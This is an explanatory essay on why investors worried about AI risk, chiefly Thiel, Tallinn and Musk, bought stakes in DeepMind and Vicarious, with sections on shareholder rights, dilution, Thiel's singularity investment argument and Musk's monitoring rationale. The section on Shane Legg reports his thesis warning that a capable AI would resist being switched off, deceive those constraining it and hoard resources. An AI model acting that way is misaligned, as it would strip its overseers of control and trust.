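# Why people who feared AI invested in DeepMind and Vicarious

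## Who the investors were and what a startup stake gives its owner

Between 2010 and 2014, three technology investors bought shares in young companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. Peter Thiel, through his venture capital firm Founders Fund, and Elon Musk invested in both DeepMind in London and Vicarious in California. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, invested in DeepMind. Before or after investing, all three gave money to charities that studied how AGI might end in disaster. People in that field use the term "existential risk" for a danger that could kill all humans or permanently ruin humanity's future.

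In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) call it a paradox that the people who say they worry most about AI are among the most determined to build it. They attribute this to the worriers' belief that they alone can keep the technology from doing harm. This explanation fits a founder who runs a laboratory much better than a shareholder with a few per cent of a company, who does not decide what it builds and may not even hear about it.

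### Thiel, Tallinn and Musk

Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal in 1998 and made tens of millions of dollars from its sale to eBay in 2002. He then started a hedge fund, Clarium, became Facebook's first outside investor and, in 2005, set up Founders Fund with two partners. He also showed an interest in AI risk that year. The Singularity Institute, a research charity that studied the dangers of superhuman AI, moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. The self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded it in 2000. That December, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Thiel began matching donations to the charity up to $100,000, and two months later he joined its advisory board. The charity is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists the Thiel Foundation's total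 as $1,627,000 as of April 2026. It is harder to say whether Thiel ever feared AI or was only interested in it. In September 2025 he told a lecture audience that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, he offered Yudkowsky as an example.

Tallinn made his money as a founding engineer at Skype, the internet-calling company. He almost certainly feared AI before he invested in DeepMind, although Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, a profile for Fortune, traces the fear to his experience as an early investor there. In a 2018 interview at Effective Altruism Global, a conference on doing the most good with one's money and career, Tallinn said that he had picked up the idea from Yudkowsky's posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky started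 his own site in February 2009, more than a year before DeepMind existed. Tallinn was persuaded by the argument about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that is good at designing AI improves itself, the improved version is even better at designing AI, and people may end up with a system that they can no longer turn off. He looked for a flaw in the argument, as a programmer looks for a bug, and did not find one. In December 2010 he and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match gifts to the Singularity Institute up to $125,000. MIRI now credits him with $1,631,447, including matching funds that his pledges drew in.

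Musk also made a fortune from the sale of PayPal, and he put the money into the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. He was the last of the three to become concerned about AI risk. Around 2012 he had lunch at SpaceX with Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, and explained that a colony on Mars would give humanity a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines, which DeepMind hoped to build, might follow the colonists there. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk had not considered this, and he soon invested in DeepMind. Later, in January 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) announced his gift to the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tallinn had co-founded.

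The order of events therefore differs among the investors, which matters for explaining why they invested. Thiel had been giving to the Singularity Institute for almost five years when his firm invested in DeepMind. Tallinn had accepted the argument for AI risk before DeepMind existed. Musk had only just encountered the idea when he invested, and buying shares was the most immediate thing he could do with his money. He became a major AI-safety donor only after Google had acquired the company.

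### Who would pay for AGI in 2010

Few others were buying stakes in these companies. After half a century of research, the AI field had produced nothing close to a human brain, and Metz and colleagues describe a time when few people were interested in it. Most commercial work was on narrow AI, meaning software for a single task. Hassabis had written narrow AI for video games before he turned to general AI in 2005, taking a doctorate in neuroscience along the way. In an August 2010 interview, The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence*, he said it would be "crazy to ignore the brain" as a guide.

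Ordinary investors were deterred partly by the timescale. A venture fund usually has about ten years to invest, sell its shares and repay its backers, and nobody could say whether AGI would take ten years or a hundred, or what a company would sell in the meantime. Tallinn, who did invest, was still scathing about the business case in 2018. He said at Effective Altruism Global that a startup proposing to do fundamental physics and then turn the results into a commercial advantage would sound silly, yet this was the typical pitch from AGI companies, and it "almost never works". He thought the best work on AI capabilities had come from universities or from walled-off parts of large companies with plenty of cash. Thiel liked unpopular bets. According to *Book review*, an online account of Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, he was comfortable with the company in 2010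 partly because backing it was so clearly contrarian.

The investors bought into AGI companies in 2010 and 2011, before big technology companies were bidding large sums for AI researchers. Prices then rose quickly. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor, and two of his students published a striking result in image recognition and then auctioned themselves to these companies. They had no product, and they stopped the bidding at $44 million.

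The Singularity Institute was one of the few organisations already paying for AGI work. Its tax filings up to 2006 gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and from 2007 as developing a safe and stable AGI. In May 2007 Thiel backed a $400,000 matching drive. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) relayed the appeal, which was for research to develop such systems. In 2008 a grant from the institute helped to start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project under the researcher Ben Goertzel, which also took over a large body of code from a private company, Novamente. The institute later lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down as its research director in 2010. Still, its donors in those years were already paying people to build AGI, on the theory that careful people ought to be the ones doing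 it. For Thiel, at least, buying shares in a company with the same goal was therefore less paradoxical than it may seem.

The people involved also knew one another. The institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which Thiel had helped to start in 2006 with Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The 2010 meeting, held in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August, drew more than 600 people. *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, has recordings of Hassabis on combining neuroscience with machine learning as "a new approach to AGI", Shane Legg on how to measure intelligence, and Yudkowsky on his own philosophy. Legg, Yudkowsky and Goertzel then sat on a panel about narrow and general intelligence. Hassabis and Legg, who were about to help found DeepMind to build AGI, were thus speaking at a conference organised by the charity of Yudkowsky,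 the man best known for warning about it. Yudkowsky also introduced Hassabis to Thiel.

That December the Thiel Foundation invited about 200 wealthy guests to San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts, where eight organisations gave talks of about five minutes each. They included the Singularity Institute, a foundation that hoped to reverse ageing and an institute that wanted to found independent cities at sea. Thiel told the guests that wholly new kinds of work would always look weird. According to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes*, he offered to match every gift up to $1,000 per guest per organisation, so he would have paid about $1.6 million if everyone had given the maximum. The evening is good evidence that work on AI risk had wealthy supporters, but weaker evidence that Thiel ranked AI above his other causes, since he made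 the same offer for all of them.

### What the shares carry

A startup funds its early years by selling new shares in rounds, often a small seed round followed by larger ones called Series A, Series B and so on. Investors in each round usually get a class of shares with some privileges and sign a shareholders' agreement with the company and its other owners. The information an investor can see and the decisions they can block depend more on this agreement than on the shares.

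The most obvious benefit of owning part of a startup is a share of the price if someone buys the company. Holders of preferred shares can normally recover what they paid before the founders and staff receive anything.

A stake also carries votes, but these give small shareholders little power. DeepMind was an English company, where ordinary decisions need more than half of the votes and major ones, such as rewriting the company's constitution, need 75 per cent. An owner with more than a quarter of the votes can therefore block a major change alone, but an owner with 1 per cent cannot block any decision.

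An investor worried about AI would want information most, but the law gives a shareholder hardly more than the annual accounts. Shareholders' agreements typically add monthly or quarterly figures, a yearly budget and perhaps a right to visit. Nearly all of this information is financial, so an investor could learn how many months of cash a laboratory had left without knowing what its researchers had recently got working.

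A seat on the board is better, because an investor director, a board member whom the investors appoint, reads the board papers, questions the founders in person and votes on budgets and strategy. Tallinn held such a seat at DeepMind, and SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a short conference biography, still mentions it. But under English law a director owes loyalty to the company, not to whoever appointed them, and must keep its secrets unless the company agrees otherwise. Someone who joined a board to watch a laboratory could therefore not simply tell the public what was happening there.

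Investors can also have vetoes under their agreement with the company, which may need their consent to issue more shares, take on large debts or sell the business. The veto usually belongs to the investors as a group, or to those with stakes above a certain size, so a small holder has to persuade the others. The parties could legally add a clause on dangerous research, but standard agreements do not have one.

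Early investors get some informal benefits. Founders who need more money return their calls, accept their advice and make introductions. These benefits may well matter more than a small shareholder's formal rights, but they depend on goodwill and on the company's need for cash, and a founder with a rich new backer no longer has to provide them.

Almost all of this ends when a buyer takes the whole company. The old owners are paid for their shares and lose their votes. The shareholders' agreement lapses, along with its information rights and vetoes, and the investor directors normally resign as part of the deal. A small holder usually can't stay on by refusing to sell, because most agreements contain a "drag-along" clause that lets a large enough majority force the rest to sell on the same terms. Metz and colleagues write that after Google bought DeepMind, Musk had made money, was unhappy,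 and was out. If the buyer pays in its own shares, the investor can still end up with a very small stake in a far larger firm. The sellers can also write conditions into the sale, as DeepMind's founders did, though the buyer then owes those promises to whoever signed the contract, on the contract's terms.

### Dilution

An investor's percentage of a company can also fall without the investor selling anything. This is called dilution, and it happens when the company issues new shares to others. In an invented example, one investor holds half of a company's 1,000,000 shares. The company then holds two funding rounds, each time issuing enough new shares to make up 25 per cent of the enlarged total, and the investor buys none of them.

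| | New shares | Total shares | Investor's shares | Investor's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | – | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 50% |
| After the first round | 333,333 | 1,333,333 | 500,000 | 37.5% |
| After the second round | 444,444 | 1,777,777 | 500,000 | 28.1% |

Each round leaves the investor with three quarters of their previous percentage, so after two rounds a 50 per cent stake becomes 50% × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 28 per cent.

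An investor who cares only about returns can happily sit out both rounds, because a smaller share need not be worth less. Suppose the first round raises £5 million for a quarter of the company. The whole company is then worth £20 million, and the investor's 37.5 per cent is worth £7.5 million. Just before the round, the company was worth £15 million, and the investor's half was also worth £7.5 million. If the second round then raises £20 million for a quarter, the company is worth £80 million and the investor's 28.1 per cent is worth £22.5 million.

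Someone who bought the shares for influence loses power as the holding shrinks. At 50 per cent, the investor could block any shareholder vote. At 28 per cent, the investor could block only major changes that need a 75 per cent majority, and a third round on the same terms would cut the holding to 21 per cent, too little to block even those. Most agreements let existing owners buy their share of each new round, but keeping 50 per cent in this example means buying half of the new shares, which would cost £2.5 million in the first round and £10 million in the second.

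## Founders Fund's investment in DeepMind, 2010 to 2013

DeepMind reached Thiel through the people around the Singularity Institute, and Shane Legg was the founder closest to them. Legg, a New Zealander, wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, who had mathematically defined an ideal agent that would do as well as possible in any environment if it had unlimited computing power. Nobody could ever build that agent, but Legg went on to ask how a very capable machine would behave. According to tianpan.co, an unofficial summary of Mallaby's book, he ended the thesis by warning that such a machine would by default resist being switched off, since it could not reach its goal once it was off. He also warned that it would deceive people who tried to constrain it and collect far more resources than its task needed. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong,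 Legg called AI his "number one risk for this century".

Hassabis met Legg in 2009 at University College London, where Legg was a postdoctoral researcher. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend of Hassabis's younger brother. Suleyman had started a telephone helpline for young Muslims and worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London, and had no technical training.

According to *Book review*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the August 2010 Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky then introduced the pair to Thiel, which led to a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco. Thiel had also opened the 2007 Summit with a party at his house, and Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* describes perhaps 100 guests drinking wine there among new abstract paintings.

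Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel. He had once been the world's second-best chess player under 14 and knew that Thiel loved the game, so he was pleased to find a chessboard in the living room. He recalled having "literally one minute" with Thiel, in a room full of other people with ideas to pitch. He used it to ask why chess was so remarkable, and his own answer was the tension between the bishop and the knight. Players value the two pieces about equally, but a bishop moves any distance along diagonals and stays on squares of one colour, while a knight makes short jumps and can reach any square. A player who trades one for the other can therefore change the character of a game without gaining or losing much. Thiel had not thought about chess in quite this way, and he agreed to a proper meeting.

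### The price

Founders Fund paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind in December 2010, according to Mallaby's account as relayed in Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*. Metz and colleagues put the investment at £1.4 million, or roughly $2.25 million, and do not give a percentage. Tianpan.co's figure of $1.85 million is a poor conversion of the same £1.4 million. Metz and colleagues also write that the founders were at work by the autumn of 2010 and already had Thiel's agreement, so the firm probably agreed in the autumn and paid at the end of the year.

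If nearly half of the company cost $2.3 million, the whole was worth a little under $5 million after the deal. This was far less than Hinton and his students fetched two years later. Mallaby attributes the low price to there being "no other capital available". A prominent AI researcher had told Hassabis that his plan was nonsense, and Hassabis had no product in mind that might earn investors a return.

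The founders' dealings with David Gammon, another early backer, illustrate how few choices they had. Gammon was an angel investor, who put his own money into very young companies. He would invest only if Hassabis and Suleyman came to his home and persuaded his wife, an artist, and their three sons, the youngest still at middle school. The family voted unanimously in favour, and Hassabis later told Mallaby that he could not have got the company off the ground without Gammon. Hassabis has called Thiel DeepMind's first major investor, but Thiel was not the only person willing to invest.

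### What Thiel wanted

Thiel explained how he thought about AI as an investor in a talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit. The "singularity" is the moment when people create machines more intelligent than themselves, after which nobody can sensibly predict what happens. Thiel's premise was that most people underestimate both the chance that the future will go far better than they expect and the chance that it will go far worse.

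He then argued that investors can only act on the good one. In the recording behind Axios' *How to invest in the singularity*, he said that someone who correctly predicts the end of the world will "still not make a lot of money". In *Peter Thiel Explains How to Invest in the Singularity* (2007), a report of the talk, he joked that an investor who hid gold coins in a remote place would find nothing left to buy, and that humans or robots would probably have taken the gold anyway. If the singularity goes well, he expected a single company or team to take over the world and be "worth more than everything else put together". On this argument, anyone who believes in the singularity has to bet on it, and the most aggressive bets are the best investments. The obvious one is a share in the company that brings the singularity about, and a cruder substitute is property in San Francisco.

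To check the argument with invented numbers, suppose an investor can put $1,000 into gold or into an AGI company that will multiply the money by 50 if it succeeds.

| | $1,000 in gold | $1,000 in the AGI company |
|---|---|---|
| The singularity goes badly | $0 | $0 |
| There is no singularity | $1,000 | $0 |
| The singularity goes well | $1,000 | $50,000 |

The first row doesn't affect the choice, because both investments are worthless in it. An investor who thinks disaster is 90 per cent likely should buy the same thing as one who thinks it is 10 per cent likely, provided they agree on the relative likelihood of the other two outcomes. With these payoffs, the company is the better buy if a good singularity is more than one forty-ninth as likely as no singularity. If the investor has only a one-in-ten chance of picking the right company, a good singularity has to be more than a quarter as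 likely as none. An investor who fears AI can therefore consistently buy AGI shares, though one who doubts that a singularity will happen probably should not.

Thiel made a similar case in an essay for the Hoover Institution and added that people who predicted financial doom had been wrong for so long that most had no money left to invest. If so, their fears would have little effect on prices.

Thiel's argument depends on the chance of disaster being fixed, whatever the investor does. This is reasonable for someone who buys a few shares in a big listed company, but much less so in a case like DeepMind's, where an investor buys nearly half of a new AGI laboratory that has hardly any other offers. That money may itself make a good or bad outcome more likely. The argument can explain why a person who fears AI would want to own part of an AGI company, but it gives no reason to think that owning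 it makes anyone safer.

An investor could also buy shares for the case in which AI goes well and give to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for the case in which it might not. Thiel was making both kinds of payment, though he is not on record as describing them this way. Founders Fund's first investment in DeepMind was larger than the total that MIRI credits to the Thiel Foundation from 2005 to the present.

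Thiel also worried about what would happen without a technological boom. In another Summit talk, which The New Atlantis covered live, he said that all credit is a claim on the future and that people can only honour those claims if the economy keeps growing. He thought global stability depended on a "Good Singularity". On this view, the world has already borrowed against the boom and will be in serious trouble if it does not arrive. Someone who believes this has a reason to want AGI built, perhaps soon, even if he thinks it dangerous.

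Nobody reports that Thiel gave safety as a reason for investing in DeepMind. Metz and colleagues do not mention such a motive, and neither do Hassabis, in his recollections of the deal, or the people who have summarised Mallaby's version of it. The omission by Metz and colleagues is fairly telling, because they do report a motive of this kind for Musk, who wanted to be closer to the creation of the technology. DeepMind's founders did talk about danger. They believed they were the right people to build AGI because they understood the risks, and Suleyman said he saw no contradiction in this, since the goal was to reduce the downsides and not to stop the work. Thiel, as a donor to the Singularity Institute, may well have liked hearing this, and Yudkowsky's introduction may have helped. But this is a guess about what attracted Thiel, and there is much better evidence for an ordinary financial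 motive.

Thiel's one recorded demand, that DeepMind move to Silicon Valley, was also commercial. According to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, Hassabis told a London audience that Thiel had never invested outside the United States, and perhaps not even outside the West Coast, and thought that nobody could build a big technology company anywhere else. Hassabis talked him out of the move because he wanted to hire from European universities and liked being some distance from investors who expected a product every few months. Thiel thus accepted an unfashionable location for a company that was already unfashionable in another way. As a contrarian he may have minded this less than most, but it was an odd concession if he wanted to keep a close eye on the laboratory.

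### Luke Nosek on the board

Founders Fund's representative on DeepMind's board was Luke Nosek, a partner who had co-founded PayPal with Thiel. In Shortform's summary of a podcast interview, *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), Mallaby gives Nosek much of the credit for the investment. Most people then regarded AI as a dead end, and Nosek's colleagues had doubts. At most venture firms a few objections from partners are enough to stop a deal, but Thiel let partners go ahead when they felt strongly enough, and Nosek did. According to tianpan.co, however, Thiel made the decision himself after a single meeting. Perhaps Thiel took to Hassabis and left Nosek to get the deal through the firm. Either way, Nosek seems to have been more committed than Thiel.

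Nosek flew to London for board meetings and kept supporting the founders when people inside Founders Fund disagreed. Mallaby portrays him as loyal to an unpopular company and does not mention him asking about safety. Nosek may have done so in private, but nobody has reported what he said at the meetings. At the end of 2013 he helped Musk look for money for a bid to rival Google's.

His formal power as a director was limited. A DeepMind spokesperson told Business Insider that the founders "always held a board majority", so they could outvote him on any board decision. The fund had much more power as a shareholder. With nearly half of the votes, it could block any major change and needed only a little support from others to win an ordinary vote. Later rounds had diluted it to about 27 per cent by the time of the sale, but it could still have blocked a major change. Founders Fund had far more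 formal power over DeepMind than Musk or Tallinn did, but there is no sign that it used that power to influence what the company researched or how carefully.

### The failed promise

By 2013 DeepMind had about fifty researchers and still no revenue. Hassabis planned a Series C round of $65 million, several times what the company had needed at the start, and he could now show investors what the earlier money had produced. His researchers were training a program to play old Atari games such as Breakout and Space Invaders using only the screen image and the score, with no knowledge of the rules. The work was a serious experiment in general learning, but Mallaby points out that it was also good marketing, because the investors had grown up with Atari.

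Founders Fund was to lead the round. A lead investor negotiates the price and usually makes one of the largest investments, and the other investors rely to some extent on its judgement. Then Nosek called Hassabis and Suleyman to say that his partners no longer wanted to go ahead. According to Blockworks, the round was nearly complete when the fund went back on a promise of $10 million, and Hassabis found a replacement only at the last moment. DeepMind came close to missing payroll. "That was deeply scary", he told Mallaby.

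The refusal probably hurt DeepMind beyond the loss of the $10 million. Founders Fund had owned a large part of the company and sat on its board for more than two years, so other investors would naturally assume that it knew something they did not. They could dismiss an outsider's refusal as a failure to understand the company, but a refusal from the largest investor would be harder to dismiss.

Accounts differ on what happened next. According to tianpan.co, Suleyman turned to Solina Chau, whose firm, Horizons Ventures, invested money for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. DeepMind had originally offered her only $2.5 million of the round, less than she wanted, and she put in $13.6 million. Founders Fund still contributed $9.2 million to preserve the relationship, and the round closed at just over $25 million. That contribution is hard to reconcile with the fund simply withdrawing its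 $10 million, unless it had promised considerably more and withdrew only part of that.

The $25 million figure is also doubtful because the unaudited accounts DeepMind filed for 2013 show £31,986,975 in cash on 31 December, about $53 million at the exchange rate of the time. A company that was short of money late in the year and then raised $25 million could not have had $53 million in the bank at year's end. Either the round raised much more, perhaps close to the original target, or DeepMind received other money as well. The near miss with payroll may also have come earlier in 2013 than tianpan.co suggests. Whatever the exact sums, Hassabis's own recollection is good evidence that the fund backed out of a commitment and that the company nearly ran out of cash as a result.

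### Why the fund backed out

Mallaby's main explanation is that by late 2012 Thiel had decided against putting more money into DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The $10 million was more than four times what the fund had paid for almost half of the company in 2010, and it would have bought a much smaller share.

AGI could already be called mainstream in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT. That year Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu bid against one another for Hinton and his students, and by the end of the year Google and Facebook were both interested in buying DeepMind. Thiel's method was to buy what other investors wrongly ignored, so he no longer had an advantage once the largest technology companies wanted the same thing, even if most of the public had still never heard of AGI.

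The other explanation, on tianpan.co, is that the partners had become anxious about what kind of company DeepMind was. It had no product or business model and did not seem to want either, and its founders were asking for a large sum to continue research that might take decades. The partners had good reason to worry, since a venture fund has a ten-year limit. The two explanations, that DeepMind was too popular and that it was too odd, are compatible if Thiel and his partners had different objections. The partners could have disliked the business all along and put up with it while it cost $2.3 million.

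This is hard to reconcile with Thiel's 2007 talk. If one company might be worth more than everything else put together, then $10 million for a stake in a leading candidate is cheap at almost any plausible valuation. He had also predicted that investors would go through manias on the way to the singularity, so rising prices should not have surprised him. He may have thought DeepMind was too unlikely to be the winner, but it seems more likely that he never meant the argument as a rule for spending the fund's money. A partner who overpaid out of enthusiasm for the singularity would have done so at the expense of the fund's backers.

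If Thiel cared even somewhat about having a worried investor inside DeepMind, the Series C was the time to act on it, because the fund's percentage was about to fall and the company was in no position to refuse its money or its requests. He could have asked for a say on dangerous research in exchange for the $10 million, or invested his own money if the fund's partners objected. Nobody reports that he did either. A worried investor might also have withdrawn in protest at what DeepMind was building, but the fund did not. The reported reasons are all about price, fashion or the business model, and a partner with no opinion about existential risk could have given every one of them.

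In Thiel's defense, he never promised to be anything other than an investor, but that makes his stake a poor example of safety-minded investment. A fund that invests on ordinary venture grounds will also leave on them, and Founders Fund left just as the laboratory was becoming good at its work and therefore more worth watching. Chau, whose reported interest was in the underlying science, stepped in.

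The episode also changed how the founders saw their backers. When people asked whether these investors would help DeepMind stay independent, Suleyman used to reply that it had Thiel, Chau and Musk, all of them billionaires. He later admitted that this was a bluff. Hassabis was tired of explaining himself to investors. After the payroll scare, he went back to an unsolicited email from Alan Eustace, who worked for Larry Page at Google.

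## Elon Musk's stake in DeepMind and his wish to keep an eye on AI

Musk came to DeepMind through Founders Fund, which also owned shares in his rocket company, SpaceX. He met Hassabis at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis then visited the SpaceX factory in Hawthorne, California. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an excerpt from Isaacson's biography of Musk, describes their conversation in a canteen overlooking the assembly lines. Musk said that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness if there were a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, since machines might surpass people and even decide to dispose of them. After almost a minute of silence, Musk decided that Hassabis might be right, and he promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind.

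In the version that Metz and colleagues tell, the machines might follow people to Mars. A colony there is a sensible precaution if AI is one more disaster on a list, but if AI can follow the colonists, the colony is no refuge and someone has to deal with the problem on Earth. Musk seems to have held both views. Buying into DeepMind fits the second, but in 2023 he was still wondering aloud to Isaacson whether people could settle Mars before AI destroyed civilisation on Earth.

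Hassabis told Musk that the AI DeepMind was building might wipe out humanity, and Musk bought shares in the company. Perhaps a founder who talked frankly about the danger seemed safer to back than one who had never thought about it.

Isaacson does not give the percentage that Musk's $5 million bought, which depends on DeepMind's valuation at the time. The stake would have been 10 per cent at a valuation of $50 million and 5 per cent at $100 million. To own more than a quarter, and so be able to block a major change alone, Musk would have had to buy in at a valuation below $20 million. He almost certainly had no veto over a sale, because when he heard that Google wanted DeepMind, he tried to raise money for a rival bid instead of refusing the deal. Nosek and Tallinn sat on the board for the investors, and nobody describes Musk as a director.

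### The reason he gave, and how it grew

Musk's earliest explanation seems to be in a CNBC television interview of 17 June 2014, five months after the Google deal. He said he was not investing "from the standpoint of actually trying to make any investment return" and that he liked "to just keep an eye on what's going on". This is the monitoring rationale, the argument that a stake is worth having because it shows the investor what a company is doing. According to BGR's *Elon Musk*, he added that he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome" in AI and mentioned the Terminator films. At the time he still had a stake in Vicarious and no longer had one in DeepMind, but Weiss (2014), in the Entrepreneur article *Elon Musk*, took his answer to cover both companies.

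There is some reason to believe him. In the same interview he said that he invested in almost nothing except SpaceX, Tesla, the solar company SolarCity and Vicarious. Since he rarely bought into other people's companies but had invested in two AGI laboratories, he was probably not just looking for good investments. On the other hand, Founders Fund had backed both laboratories, and its partners included his old PayPal colleagues Thiel and Nosek, so he may partly have been joining his friends' deals. He also gave this reason after the sale of DeepMind had already made him money, when it was easy to say that he had not invested for profit.

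Later accounts give Musk a stronger and more specific motive. In an article about his fear of a hostile AI, Fortune (2017) quoted the CNBC interview and concluded that the worry "drove him to invest in DeepMind". In the interview, Musk had said only that he liked to keep an eye on things. Isaacson (2023) adds the canteen, the silence and the sum, and says Musk invested to monitor what DeepMind was doing, whereas Musk in 2014 had spoken of AI in general. The word "monitor" is Isaacson's, in a paraphrase written more than ten years after the event. Metz and colleagues report that Musk wanted to be closer to the technology's creation, which sounds as much like curiosity as caution.

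Musk later sued OpenAI, which he had co-founded in 2015, and his lawyers retold the DeepMind story. The *Complaint* (2024), which Morgan Chu and colleagues filed for him in a California court, describes the visit to the SpaceX factory, Musk's growing concern and his attempt to stop the sale to Google. It omits that he owned part of DeepMind. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), which Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen drafted for the later federal case, also omits his stake and goes straight from his worries to his discovery of the Google deal. It adds that Musk was well known for opposing closed technology and therefore did not want AGI in Google's hands. But DeepMind was a private company before Google bought it, and nobody reports that Musk asked it to open up its technology in return for his $5 million.

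These filings contain lawyers' allegations, which Musk did not swear to. He testified under oath at the trial in April 2026, but the testimony that newspapers reported was about why he started OpenAI, not why he bought shares in DeepMind. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he compared AI to a "very smart child" that nobody can control once it has grown up but that people can raise to be honest and good. Someone who believes this should want to help shape AI, which an investor who only watches does not do. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) adds that he told the court AI would be safe only if people trying to profit from it did not control it. DeepMind was a for-profit company when he invested, as his own lawyers had pointed out in 2024, and so is xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had no objection to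 profit as long as he expected to be in charge. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but the case was about OpenAI and did not settle why he had invested in DeepMind.

The danger in these accounts also changed. In 2014 Musk was talking about machines that might turn on people. In February 2016 he wrote to his OpenAI colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, which collects emails from the lawsuit, reads this as a complaint about Hassabis. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". Hassabis, who had warned Musk about AI, had become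 one of the main dangers in Musk's mind. Musk may have learned about Hassabis's ambitions while he was a DeepMind shareholder. But the 2016 email was about hiring, and by then Musk was competing with DeepMind for the same researchers, so rivalry explains it at least as well.

Musk's 2014 remark is probably the most reliable guide to his motive because he claimed the least in it. He was interested in AI, somewhat worried about it, and could easily spare the money.

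### Whether a small shareholder can watch a laboratory

Watching a laboratory makes the world safer only if the investor learns something outsiders don't know, understands what it means and can act on it. If the investor has an even chance of doing each, independently of the others, the chance of doing all three is one in eight.

Without a board seat, Musk was probably entitled to little more than financial figures. Accounts of his investment do not describe research briefings or visits to the London office, but they suggest that he could talk to Hassabis. Musk knew enough about DeepMind to describe it to Larry Page of Google a few weeks after the canteen conversation, and in the last stage of the Google deal Hassabis spent an hour on a call with him. That is good access for a small shareholder, though a famous entrepreneur could probably have had much of it without owning shares, as Musk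 did in the canteen.

The sale to Google is the best test of how much Musk learned about DeepMind by owning a stake in it. Google was already interested in the company by the end of 2012. According to Isaacson, Musk heard of Google's plan to buy it at the end of 2013, and the deal became public in January 2014. Hassabis had reasons to keep the negotiations quiet, and few small shareholders would have heard much sooner. Still, the sale was the most important event at DeepMind while Musk owned part of it, and he learned of it only when the deal was nearly done.

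Musk may have learned more about the science. DeepMind was showing investors its Atari-playing program during 2013 and published the first paper on it that December, so an investor who saw an early demonstration would have been some months ahead of the public. A stake in a research company usually gives only a short lead like this, because scientists want to publish, and the lead is useful only if the investor can act on it in that time. Musk had also said that he wanted to follow AI in general, but big technology companies and universities were doing much of the important work, and a stake in DeepMind or Vicarious gave him no view of it.

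Musk was better placed than most investors to understand what he saw, since he ran engineering companies and was used to questioning specialists. But he was not an AI researcher, and in 2012 the danger was new to him. He had heard of it from Hassabis, so he was relying on the man he wanted to monitor to tell him what the warning signs were. He would have needed an independent adviser to say whether a program that learned Breakout from the screen was a step towards the machines Hassabis had described or just good at games, and even experts disagreed about that. Musk never said publicly what sort of result would have alarmed him enough to act.

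Musk's later emails give some idea of his judgement, although he wrote them years after he had lost his stake. In February 2016 he thought that DeepMind was "obviously making major progress", and he was right. A month later its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In December 2018 he put the chance of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. Four years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google had to catch up. OpenAI did change dramatically in 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm and took a large investment from Microsoft, but Musk's certainty still casts doubt on his judgement. He may have known more about DeepMind than he shared, but the evidence he sent his colleagues of its strength was a New York Times article about its chess program, AlphaZero, with a comment that DeepMind was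 doing "a lot more than this".

The third requirement, being able to act, was the hardest for Musk to meet. He could not outvote the founders. Selling his shares would not have taken money out of the laboratory, because the buyer would have paid him and DeepMind would have kept what it had raised. He would have had real leverage only when DeepMind needed more cash. It needed cash badly in 2013, and he could have offered money then on condition that outsiders review the riskier research. Nobody reports that he made such an offer. DeepMind used his name as well as his money, since he was one of the billionaires in Suleyman's bluff.

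Musk bid against Google for DeepMind and failed. Google's purchase ended whatever rights he had as a shareholder, and he later got a seat on a safety council through an agreement with Page. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, who had been discussing AI with Musk since OpenAI's founding, wrote to him that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down. She thought Musk underestimated his own influence over Hassabis. Musk replied, "I doubt I could do so in a meaningful way." By then he was a competitor rather than an investor, so this is not direct evidence of what he thought in 2012 or 2013. But he was also far richer and more famous than he had been as a DeepMind shareholder, and had known Hassabis for six years, and he still doubted that he could meaningfully change what the laboratory did.

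Musk got his $5 million back with a profit, so he could reasonably call the investment a success even if it gave him only a little useful information. If his money helped DeepMind to build dangerous technology sooner, any harm would have fallen on other people.
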